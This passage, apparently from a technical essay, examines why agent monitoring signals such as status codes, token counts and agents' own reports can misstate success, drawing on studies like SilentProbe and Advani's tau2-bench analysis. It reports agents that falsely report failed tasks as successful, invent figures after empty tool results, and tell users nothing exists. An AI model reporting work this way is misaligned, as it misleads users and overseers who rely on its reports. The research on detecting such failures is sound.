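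If the server leaves the flag out, the client assumes that the call succeeded, according to a comment in the Go project's code for an older version of the protocol. So if a booking tool catches an exception and returns the text "something went wrong" without setting the flag, the client will treat the call as a success, and only a model that reads the text may notice the problem. The protocol also lets a server publish the format its results must follow, and the client should check them against it. This check can detect that a temperature isn't a number, but not that the number is wrong.

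A2A's completed state sounds closer to situated success than the other signals do, but the agent that did the work decides whether to report it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the state as a task that "has finished successfully" and names no test that the work must pass. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents cooperate without having to share their plans, memory or tools, so the client usually has little to judge by except the report and any output that comes with it. A completed task accepts no further messages, so a client that finds a mistake has to open a new task.

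A client can ask for the call that starts a task to return as soon as the task exists, in which case a successful return does not show whether the work was done. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 of the protocol renamed the "completed" state and related states, so a monitor that searches for the old name will miss finished tasks.

### A success code for a request the service misread

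Ana's booking service at least carried out the request it received. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies services that return 200 for a request they have only partly interpreted. Its opening example uses four calls to a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. The calls differ only in how they write the filters for seniority and company headcount.

| Call | Employees | Seniority | Records returned |
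|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | vp | 28,417 |
| 2 | 51,200 | vice_president | 0 |
| 3 | 51-200 | vp | 160,884 |
| 4 | no filter | vp | 160,884 |

All four calls returned 200 without an error field. The service requires a comma in a range, so "51,200" means 51 to 200 employees, and it accepts the term *vp* but not *vice_president*. Call 2 therefore returns no records, just as it would if companies of that size had no vice presidents. In call 3 the range is written with a hyphen, so the service ignores it and returns exactly as many records as in call 4, which has no employee filter. If call 1 applied the filter correctly, about 82% of the records in call 3 fall outside the requested range. Li and colleagues consider call 3 the more dangerous failure, because an empty result may at least look suspicious.

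Nobody can recognize such a failure from one response. SilentProbe therefore compares three calls for each parameter:

1. The **base call** (C) leaves the parameter out. The probe sends it twice to see whether the results are stable.
2. The **valid call** (A) adds the parameter with a value that the service accepts.
3. The **perturbed call** (B) changes that value in a way that a language model might plausibly write it, for instance with a synonym, capital letters or a different separator.

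The probe reduces each response to a signature, sig, made up of the number of results and a fingerprint of the first five. The comparison then gives a verdict on the perturbed call:

- If the vendor or a validator in front of it rejects B, the failure is an *honest error*.
- If sig(B) = sig(A), the service understood the variant, and nothing is wrong.
- If B is empty and A is not, the result is a *silent empty*.
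- If sig(B) = sig(C), the parameter had no effect, and the result is a *silent drop*.
- In any other case, the service took the value to mean something else, a *silent coercion*.

For the employee filter in the table, call 4 is the base call, call 1 is the valid call and call 3 is the perturbed call. Calls 3 and 4 match, so the verdict is a silent drop. For the seniority filter, call 1 is the valid call and call 2 is the perturbed call. The verdict is a silent empty.

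The method works only for parameters that visibly change the result when their value is valid. If sig(A) = sig(C), a discarded filter looks the same as one that excludes nothing. Li and colleagues left out 42 of 135 parameters for this reason. Some of the 42 may be filters that the service always discards, so the study's count of silent failures is more likely too low than too high. They left out another 22 because the service rejected the value used as the valid one. The equality test also has to allow for changing data, since one base call returned 3,216,043 records and, moments later, 3,216,042.

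That left 219 perturbed calls to services from 27 vendors. The best predictor of the outcome was how a vendor had published its rules. Some rules are in the schema, a machine-readable description of the parameters, for example as a complete list of permitted values, while others appear only in prose. Excluding variants that a service interpreted as intended, all 111 perturbed calls to parameters with machine-checkable rules returned an explicit error. Where the rule appeared only in prose, 44 of 61 calls failed silently.

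The figure of 111 out of 111 is weak evidence about the vendors. All requests went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface, and Monid's validator issued 110 of those errors before the request reached a vendor. The comparison mostly shows that a validator can enforce a rule written in a schema but not one written as a sentence. An agent that calls a vendor directly, without a validator, may not get the same protection.

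Li and colleagues declare their affiliation with Monid as a competing interest. They argue that the findings reflect badly on Monid's suppliers and don't promote Monid. But the findings also make a validating intermediary look useful, so a replication by people outside the company would be worth having. Li and colleagues released an identifier for every call, which helps make that possible. The services tested were all read-only and cost at most two US cents a call, so the results may not carry over to services that make bookings or payments.

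How often agents encounter such parameters is less certain. Li and colleagues audited 2,501 public descriptions of services and found a machine-checkable rule for only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one rule appeared in prose but not in the schema. But only 0.3% of public parameters had a list of permitted values that appeared only in prose, the problem behind the *vice_president* failure, compared with 2.4% of parameters at Monid. One likely reason is that developers often generate public descriptions from source code, which already contains the list.

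### What the agents did next

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary tasks to twelve models and ran the resulting calls against the live services. One parameter, for a person's department, had the description "Person department(s), e.g. 'executive'", which names only one of the 18 accepted terms. In all 88 attempts, the models failed to find an accepted term. After Li and colleagues added the full vocabulary to the schema, the models failed in none of 89 attempts. For two other parameters, whose descriptions already listed the vocabulary in prose, the models had failed in only 9 of 178 attempts before any change. This suggests that the models can follow a vocabulary when it is provided, and that a better model would not help much when it is undocumented.

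In another experiment, the agent received the real result and could call again before answering. Ninety-four runs ended on an empty result. In 11 of them (12%), the agent had tried a different value, which Li and colleagues count as detecting the failure, but none of the 11 repaired it. This is partly due to how the runs were selected, because a run that recovered would presumably not have ended on an empty result. The retries also show why recovery was unlikely. Agents looking for information security staff tried *information_security*, then *security*, then *cybersecurity*, but the term that the service accepted was *it*. One agent looking for engineers dropped the filter at one point and received 42,619,384 records.

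A judge model classified the answers from the 94 runs. In 41% of runs, the agent told the user that no matching people existed, and in 28% it did so without hedging. In 12%, it invented a figure, such as 5 to 7 million engineers at US companies, after the tool returned nothing. In control runs, where the query was valid and returned real records, the models did not claim that no matching people existed, which suggests that the empty result caused the false statements.

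Two further vendors produced no silent empties in 355 tool calls. One required language codes such as *en* and *fr*, which every model could supply although the vendor's description did not list them. The other described a car's condition as "used or new" but also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked to find certified pre-owned cars, the models chose *used* in all 23 cases and received plausible listings of the wrong kind. SilentProbe cannot detect this error because the call is valid and the result is neither empty nor the same as the base call's. As with Ana's 11 o'clock flight, detecting it requires knowing what the user wanted.

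### Gray failure

A service that answers every call with 200 will look healthy to its operators. A related problem in cloud systems is *gray failure*, a term that Peng Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. In a gray failure, a component degrades and disrupts the application, but the failure detector still reports the component as healthy. The defining property is *differential observability*, meaning that the application can observe a fault that the detector cannot.

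Suppose a server's disk is failing, and a detector sends the server a small request every few seconds. The server answers from memory, so the detector keeps recording 200 status codes while a customer's query that needs the disk hangs. The detector's records are accurate, but they concern a request that no customer makes. Steinder and Franke describe the same weakness in the liveness probes of Kubernetes, a widely used system that restarts programs when they stop responding. These probes cannot distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one when both return a 200.

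The people-search service in SilentProbe resembles a gray failure in that the caller experiences a problem that the operator's measurements leave out. The difference is that nothing in the service has degraded; it consistently handles unfamiliar values leniently. A gray failure caused by a failing disk ends when the disk is replaced, but a new server running the same code would still discard the hyphenated range.

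### Eight weeks of silent incidents

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, extends the idea of gray failure to language models. He runs a personal assistant that collects notes, writes digests and sends them to its user by chat. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which the assistant was failing while every automated indicator stayed green. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, and at the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 further checks.

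In one incident, a single malformed character in some collected text caused a program to send a truncated request, and the receiving software correctly returned HTTP 400, the code for a bad request. But a logging function wrote the error message to the program's standard output, where the calling script read its data, so error messages filled a cache that should have held signals from about 290 notes. A language model was then used to find themes in that cache. It produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to the user as a routine digest.

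The status code was correct when the server set it, but it then became ordinary text, and a model tasked with finding a story in text produced one from it. Wu calls this *fail-plausible*, and four of the 22 incidents are of this kind. He considers it worse than gray failure, in which a detector lacks a signal, because a person receives a convincing false signal. The most important part of the repair was a single redirection that sent error messages to a separate channel from the data.

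Other incidents involved codes that were empty or had lost their meaning:

- Sixty-seven of the checks passed for months because the software that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field. It found nothing, executed an empty program and recorded a pass.
- An evening digest failed for two days with HTTP 502, the code for a bad response from a server further along. The real cause was a backup provider's exhausted quota. The provider had explained this in its response, but three layers of software each discarded some of the detail, and the operator received little more than the number.
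- A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system denied access to the disk. It also denied access to the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output, and the diagnosis recorded this as normal.

The backup incident repeats, on a single computer, the failure described in SilentProbe, where a tool returns an empty result without an error. Wu's tools could not distinguish missing data from data they lacked permission to read.

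A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures. Unit tests found almost none, but this reflects how the incidents were selected, since a fault that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found none that the checks in place at the time could have fully prevented. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 of the 15 from happening again.

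The study covers only one system. Wu and the AI model Claude classified the incidents themselves, and Claude also helped build the system and write the paper. The study includes only failures somebody eventually noticed, so it cannot show how common silent failures are. It is useful for its causal chains, which Wu has published in full.

### Errors reported for work that succeeded

Unlike the signals above, a timeout usually does not come from the service handling the request. The caller's own software, or a gateway between the caller and the service, produces it when no response arrives within a set period. The service may still have done the work, as with Ana's change request, and a retry may then do it twice.

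Even a low rate of lost replies adds up. Suppose that an agent requests 1,000 refunds, that the payment service carries out every request it receives, and that one reply in a hundred goes missing. If the agent repeats each request until it gets an answer, the expected number of refunds is

1,000 / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1,010

The trace will show 1,000 successful refunds, about ten of them on a retry after a timeout. A monitor that counts final outcomes will report 100% success, although the company has paid about ten refunds too many.

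Whether a retry is safe depends on the operation. Programmers call an operation *idempotent* if doing it twice has the same intended effect as doing it once. Setting Ana's seat to 14C is idempotent, but refunding 50 euros is not. The HTTP standard advises clients not to repeat a non-idempotent request automatically unless they know that the repeat is harmless or that the server never applied the original. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique key to a request and reuse it for a retry, so the service can detect the duplicate and return the first result instead of paying again.

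Agents complicate this solution because the retry may come from the model. If the model reads "timeout" and writes a new tool call, a harness that creates a key for each call will give the retry a new key, and the service will treat it as a second refund. The key has to be tied to the refund the user asked for. MCP's message identifiers cannot serve this purpose because they identify individual messages. For instance, when a server requests more input and the client sends the call again, the protocol requires a new identifier even though the action is the same.

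The *isError* flag does not show whether a retry is safe. The MCP specification uses the same flag for a wrongly formatted date and a failure of an outside service, and encourages models to correct themselves and retry. Retrying after a wrong date is safe because nothing has happened yet. But an outside service may have failed after it paid a refund, and a retry could pay it again. The model can distinguish these cases only from the error text, and only if the tool's author included that information.

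In A2A, a client can ask another agent to cancel a task that is taking too long, but the specification does not guarantee that cancellation will succeed, since the task may already have completed. A client that requests cancellation of a booking and immediately hands the job to a second agent can end up with two bookings.

Some error codes are misleading about the cause of a failure. One vendor in the SilentProbe study answered callers who sent requests too quickly with HTTP 400, which means the request is invalid, instead of 429, which means there were too many requests. An agent that relies on the 400 will start changing correct parameters. Li and colleagues distinguished rate limiting from bad parameters by spacing out their requests and repeating each one that failed, because a service rejects a bad parameter every time. They could repeat requests freely because their calls only read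 data.

An accurate error code can also do damage if other software responds too drastically to it. In one of Wu's incidents, a new retry helper, added to fix an earlier silent failure, passed on its error code to twenty scripts that were set to stop at any nonzero code. All twenty stopped partway through without an alert.

### What status codes are good for

A status code arrives with the response, so a harness can check it on every call without a second model or a person. Codes can also distinguish between faults that require different actions. HTTP 401 means the caller has to log in, 404 means the server found nothing at that address, and 429 means the caller should slow down. An agent that receives the correct code can often choose what to do immediately.

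The most useful errors come before the work starts. If a validator rejects a request without forwarding it, the agent can retry without risking a duplicate. In the SilentProbe study, all 113 rejections by Monid's validator named the faulty parameter and listed its permitted values. All 14 rejections by vendors contained only the words "Invalid input: HTTP 400", which left the agent to guess what was wrong. Vendors can improve on this by putting more of their rules into schemas. When the schema listed the permitted values, the models wrote a value outside the list in only 3 of 395 calls, and a validator would have caught those three.

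Error codes are more reliable than success codes, although a request that times out may still have succeeded, and a code can name the wrong cause. A 401 is good evidence that an agent's login has expired, and an engineer who sees it can fix the login within minutes. Without the code, she would know only that a booking was missing, and would have to check the model, the harness, the airline and the request to find out why.

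## Token counts and other measures of activity

A token count measures how much text a model processed, whether or not the work achieved anything, while a status code at least records the outcome of one operation. Token counts appear on bills and in most traces, and people use them as a proxy for a run's cost, effort and progress. Of these, only cost is close to what a token count measures.

### What the number contains

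*FlowPlan* (2026), a study of ways to make coding agents cheaper, adds up four components that model providers report:

- *Input tokens* are the part of the prompt that the provider processes from scratch.
- *Cache-write tokens* are prompt tokens newly stored for reuse.
- *Cache-read tokens* are prompt tokens retrieved from that store.
- *Output tokens* are what the model writes. They usually include reasoning tokens, the working that many models produce before they answer.

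Agents use far more input than output because the harness typically sends the whole conversation again in every round. Suppose that each round adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. Over *n* rounds the model then reads

2,000 · (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 · n(n + 1)

tokens, which is 110,000 for ten rounds and 420,000 for twenty. Doubling the rounds almost quadruples the count, although the amount of new text only doubles. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed 3.1 million agent calls at JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The median call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received.

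Cost tracks token count fairly closely, since providers bill by the token. But prices differ between models and components, so a run that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the text that tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns looking for the missing information.

Token counts have some support as a measure of effort. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with the time people took on the same questions, and found that the two tend to rise together even after allowing for question length. The link is looser for agents. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents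 fix real bugs in published software. Of the problems that human experts had estimated would take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem estimated to take over an hour. The count also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems.

Progress is the weakest of the three readings, because the count rises just as fast when an agent repeats work without getting closer to finishing. Counts of calls, steps and seconds have the same defect, since all of them rise when an agent repeats a failed request. Seconds also rise when a server is slow. The EmailBench agent that created a second set of the same folders made 29 calls, which an engineer who saw only the count would probably have taken as a sign of diligence. The SkillHorizon agent would probably have looked efficient because it used only a tenth of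 its permitted tool attempts, but it left 70 pages undone.

### Hard tasks and long runs

Whether runs that use more tokens succeed more often depends on what one compares. For example, an agent might attempt an easy task and a hard task 100 times each. A run counts as long if it uses more than 10,000 tokens.

| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 64 of 80 succeed (80%) | 18 of 20 succeed (90%) |
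| Hard task | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 24 of 80 succeed (30%) |
| Both together | 68 of 100 succeed (68%) | 42 of 100 succeed (42%) |

On either task, long runs do better by ten percentage points. In the bottom row they do worse by 26, because most of the long runs come from the hard task. Someone who read only that row might cap the agent at 10,000 tokens and make it worse at both tasks. (The reverse can happen too. Tokens can go with success across a mixed set of tasks and against it on each one.)

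In the data from Bai and colleagues, the relation between token use and accuracy depends on whether problems, models or runs are compared. Problems that used more tokens had lower accuracy, presumably because hard problems take longer and fail more often. Models that used more tokens were generally more accurate, although Kimi-K2 used the most and scored the lowest. To compare runs on the same problem, the team had each model attempt every problem four times and ranked the four runs by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases used up to 30 times as many tokens.

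In the runs that used the most tokens, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. Agents also used more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues suspect that models cannot reliably recognize problems they are unable to solve. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another study of agents on this family of tests, in which failed attempts used four times the resources of successful ones on average.

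Several studies have found that accuracy on a given question rises with reasoning length up to a point and then declines. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) sampled many answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and found this pattern in a small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled the lengths for each problem in a mathematics competition to run from 0 to 1, and found the same pattern in Qwen3 and gpt-oss. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several more studies with this result.

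*Thoughtology* also reports that correct reasoning is shorter on average than incorrect reasoning. That average mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question, and models both reason longer and make more mistakes on hard questions. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared answers to the same question and still found that shorter ones were generally more accurate. Combining results from different questions can exaggerate this relationship or hide it. For Claude 3.7, length and accuracy were unrelated across a full set of difficult science questions, but related within the group labelled "Hard Graduate".

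Even a comparison on one question does not settle what would happen if the model wrote less, because an answer may be long because the model lost its way. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) tested this more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, with a reward for brevity. The model's reasoning became shorter at every level of difficulty. Its accuracy hardly changed on the hardest questions and improved on those it had previously answered correctly between a quarter and half of the time. This suggests that some of the length had reduced its accuracy, though larger models may behave differently.

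Recent comparisons between whole agents show a less consistent relationship between token use and success. *SREGym* (2026) has agents diagnose and repair faults in running software services. Claude Code achieved the highest success rate. Stratus, a specialized agent, came within six percentage points of it using a small fraction of the tokens, while Codex used the most tokens and did worse than Claude Code. But in *SWE-bench Science* (2026), a set of 119 programming tasks from scientific software, GPT-5.6 Sol produced much shorter outputs than the best agent and solved fewer tasks, 40.3% against 47.9%. The shorter outputs may be part of the reason. Agents differ in their models and harnesses as well as their token use, so neither result shows how changing an agent's token budget would affect its success.

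### Tokenmaxxing

In early 2026, several technology companies measured their employees by how many tokens they used. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, thought something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 did not use $250,000 worth of tokens. Using as many tokens as possible to look productive became known as "tokenmaxxing".

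An employee at Meta used company data to build an internal ranking called "Claudeonomics". It covered more than 85,000 people, listed the top 250 and awarded titles such as "Token Legend". Gergely Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes a report by The Information that Meta's employees used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 700 million each. Nobody outside Meta knows what the tokens cost. Orosz calculated $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, but thought discounts could reduce this to something over $100 million. An IBTimes UK headline, *Meta Employees Burned $221M in AI Tokens in One Month*, gives a different figure. Even for measuring cost, a token total is of little use without the prices and the share of tokens that came from the cache.

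Meta took the ranking down in April, within about two days of The Information's report. Engineers there told Orosz that many colleagues ran agents that used huge numbers of tokens for little or no result. A Microsoft engineer described asking an agent questions that the documentation already answered, and having it build prototypes only to throw them away. He did this because he was afraid of being seen to use too little AI, not to top a ranking. At Salesforce, where a desktop tool showed each engineer a minimum expected spend, some engineers had agents build products unrelated to their work.

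Amazon also had a ranking. Employees ran the company's internal AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their counts, according to a Financial Times report that Roytburg (2026) summarizes for Fortune in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Amazon had told them that usage would not affect performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching it anyway. The Miami Herald, citing Business Insider, reports that the company shut the ranking down on 29 May and replaced it with a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

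These accounts rest on press reports and a handful of mostly anonymous engineers, and no published figure gives the share of tokens that was padding. But the spending was high enough to change company policy. *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 a month per employee. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers 'Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For'* reports that Microsoft introduced limits for its engineers in August. The research firm SemiAnalysis spoke to more than 50 corporate customers and found that most now had AI budgets, some as low as $250 per employee a month and others around $2,000.

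The rankings had a reasonable purpose, because a team cannot benefit from a tool that nobody tries. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, writes for DORA, a long-running research programme on what makes software teams effective. In DORA's survey, about 30% of developers trusted AI output little or not at all. Conaway accepts that a ranking can prompt hesitant developers to experiment, and that high counts can lead managers to people whose working methods are worth passing on, but concludes that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. One drawback is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target.

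Shopify seems to have had some of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. It renamed its ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and its head of engineering asks the heaviest users what they are working on, which would probably expose anyone who was inflating their usage.

A token total is a crude measure even of adoption. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dispute over whether Google's engineers had adopted AI. Google pointed to 40,000 people who used agents every week, and its critic, the engineer Steve Yegge, replied with a threshold of four million tokens a day. Both could be right, because usage is very uneven. At JetBrains, the heaviest third of users accounted for 79% of all tokens. The share of engineers who use an agent on most working days would be a better measure, because it does not jump when a new model processes more text per call.

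### From activity to results

JetBrains set no spending target, so its data show how well the token count follows output when people have little reason to inflate it. Agarwal and colleagues tracked 404 engineers for five weeks and compared the tokens they used with their commits, which are saved sets of code changes. They separated comparisons between people from comparisons between weeks for the same person, for the same reason that one should keep tasks apart.

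For a given engineer, commits rose roughly in proportion to tokens to the power 0.13, so a week with twice the usual tokens had about 9% more commits. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as their colleagues had about 8% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (at the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (at the 10th).

Some of the remainder is useful work. In an anonymous company survey, technical staff had used their coding agent for something other than writing code in 89% of cases, such as analysing data or planning, and much of this never leads to a commit. But about half of the substantive answers to a question about lost time were about wrong or poor output. A token count includes both kinds of use without distinguishing them. JetBrains also sells AI tools, so some of the usage may be staff testing the company's own products.

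Commits are themselves a measure of activity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked beyond commits, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their work changed. The table shows their estimates for each measure after adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, as multiples of its level without the tools. A repository holds the code of one project, a pull request is a proposed change that awaits review, and a release is a finished version for people to use.

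| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Part of this gap comes from the method. Demirer and colleagues calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents cannot release software themselves, according to Eastwood's summary for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*. But the gap also appears for autocomplete and interactive agents. Interactive agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to work that still depends on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch.

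Four large app marketplaces received more new apps from mid-2025 onwards, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data cannot distinguish these explanations.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a code change that has become part of the product. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, 2.09 times the baseline. He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46 times, because some of the growth was common to everyone in the company.

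Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly token spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about a 20-fold increase. Pull requests increased about 1.7-fold over the same months, so the token cost per pull request rose roughly 12-fold.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, even though a target of this kind gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of changes that undo earlier ones fell slightly, and He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because the review process had changed. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while AI tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%.

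Neither study observed whether anyone's problem got solved. Demirer and colleagues come closest, with data on downloads and ratings, but a download does not show that the app did what its user wanted, and their data leave out software that companies build for themselves. He and colleagues had no data from the company's customers, and state that their checks "do not show the value of the added code". A single bug fix among the extra pull requests may still have mattered a great deal to a customer, and neither the doubling nor the flat merge rate would show it.

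### Budgets, loops and cost per verified success

Token counts suit budgets because they measure the resource being budgeted. Totals over several weeks work best. At JetBrains, five-week totals ranked engineers consistently, while rankings from any two single weeks agreed only moderately. Managers also have to revisit budgets when models change, since token use was about 45% higher for the same number of commits in weeks on a newly released model. Caps save money but stop useful work along with useless work. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that companies first try to make each call cheaper, for example by caching repeated text and sending routine requests to cheaper models.

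A sudden rise in the token count can also reveal a loop. Shopify cuts off an employee's access when spending spikes within a day and restores it if the spike was deliberate. According to Orosz, this has caught runaway agents and uncovered faults in the company's own systems. A threshold for single runs needs to allow for normal variation. If the highest count among four normal runs is about twice the lowest, an alarm at double the usual count will often go off for no reason. Repeated views and edits of the same file are a more specific sign of a loop, and an engineer can look for them once a high count has drawn attention to a run. No upper limit will catch an agent that gives up early, because such a run uses few tokens.

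Tokens become informative about results only in combination with a separate check of those results. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) defines "tokens-to-success" as the average number of tokens in runs that passed verification, and always reports it together with the success rate. Both numbers are necessary because the average leaves out the failed runs, and someone has to pay for those too. The two combine into the cost per verified success. If *s* is the share of runs that succeed, *c₁* the average cost of a successful run and *c₀* that of a failed one, then

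cost per verified success = c₁ + c₀ · (1 − s) / s

The second term is the cost of failed runs per successful run. The example below uses invented prices and assumes that a failed run costs four times as much as a successful one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Verified successes in 100 runs | 40 | 80 |
| Cost of a successful run | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Cost of a failed run | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Average cost of a run | $1.40 | $1.60 |
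| Cost per verified success | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Agent A costs less per run than Agent B, and its successful runs cost half as much, but its cost per completed task is 75% higher when failed runs are included. If verifying each run takes a dollar's worth of someone's time, the cost per completed task rises to $6.00 for A and $3.25 for B.

The comparison is fair only if both agents attempt the same tasks, and few companies have the records to make it for everyday work. Mike Fuller of the Tokenomics Foundation, quoted in ITPro's *From tokenmaxxing to valuemaxxing*, expects a common format soon for linking token spending to pieces of work, but sees no standard for linking that work to results. Companies may instead divide spending by something easier to count, such as runs that end without an error. If 95 of each agent's 100 runs ended that way, agent A would appear to cost $1.47 per success and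 agent B $1.68, and the company would buy agent A even though it fails in 60 of its 100 runs.

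## Agents' reports, model judges and test suites

Calculating the cost per verified success requires a way to verify success. An engineer can accept the agent's own report, have another model judge the run, or run a test suite. Unlike a status code or a token count, each of these methods is meant to show whether the task succeeded, but they rely on different evidence.

| Signal | Evidence behind it | What it misses |
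|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The conversation and the tool results that the agent received | Anything no tool returned, and any change since the agent last looked |
| Model judge | A record of the run, sometimes with the task's requirements | The state of the environment, except where the record shows it |
| Test suite | The finished work or final state, compared with conditions that somebody wrote down | Anything that nobody wrote down |

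### How often agents falsely report success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents report a failed task as done. Its main data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. A simulated customer makes a request, the agent responds and calls tools, and a program then compares the final state with the one the task requires. By this measure, 8,146 runs succeeded and 1,730 failed.

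Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for two sets of phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been processed" and "you're all set" counted as a claim of success. Phrases such as "I cannot", "transferring you to a human" and "shall I proceed" counted as an admission that the task was unfinished. A failed run with only a claim of success is a false success, one with only an admission is an honest failure, and one with both or neither is unclear.

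| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure | Unclear | False successes as % of all apparent successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 | 11 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 | 12 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 44 | 20 | 7 |

A customer who is told that her refund is on its way needs to know how likely that is to be wrong. The last column, calculated from Advani's counts, is closer to that probability. It divides the false successes by the sum of false and true successes, which assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of success. Some probably did not, for instance because refusing the request was the right outcome, so the true shares are likely to be somewhat higher.

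On these figures, an agent's report is some evidence that a run succeeded. About 22% of all airline runs failed, compared with about 11% of those that appeared successful. An 11% failure rate is still far too high for a company that issues refunds based on such reports.

Telecom differs because the simulated customer can check the state independently and may discover a false claim before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain where the customer can make this check, it produced only 15 false successes, and its tasks differ from the others in other ways too.

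The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the runs Advani inspected, Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned that the requested action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

A person checked 200 of the labels and agreed with 91.5% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Still, phrase matching is a rough way to decide what an agent claimed, so Advani repeated the study on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate personal apps such as e-mail, payments and music. At the end of a task, an AppWorld agent can write "success" or "fail" in a database field, so there is no wording to interpret.

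Two of the four agent designs in AppWorld never reported "fail". In 4,680 runs, they reported "success" 2,602 times and gave no status in the rest, so their reports could not be used to tell good work from bad. Advani excluded them. The other two designs reported a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) they reported "success". They reported "success" 2,014 times in all, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

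That figure is weak evidence about current agents, because the models behind it, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, date from 2024 or earlier. The differences between apps may persist in newer models. False success made up the largest share of failures in apps where tasks mainly involve reading, such as Spotify (94.5%), and the smallest share in Amazon (65.2%), where the agent has to place an order or make a payment, and a missing order is harder to overlook than an incomplete search.

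### Why model judges missed false successes

The usual remedy is to have a second model read the record of a run and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani gave five judge models a sample of about 95 false successes and 105 true ones from tau2-bench. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level, and Advani converted these into a score for how likely the run was to be a false success.

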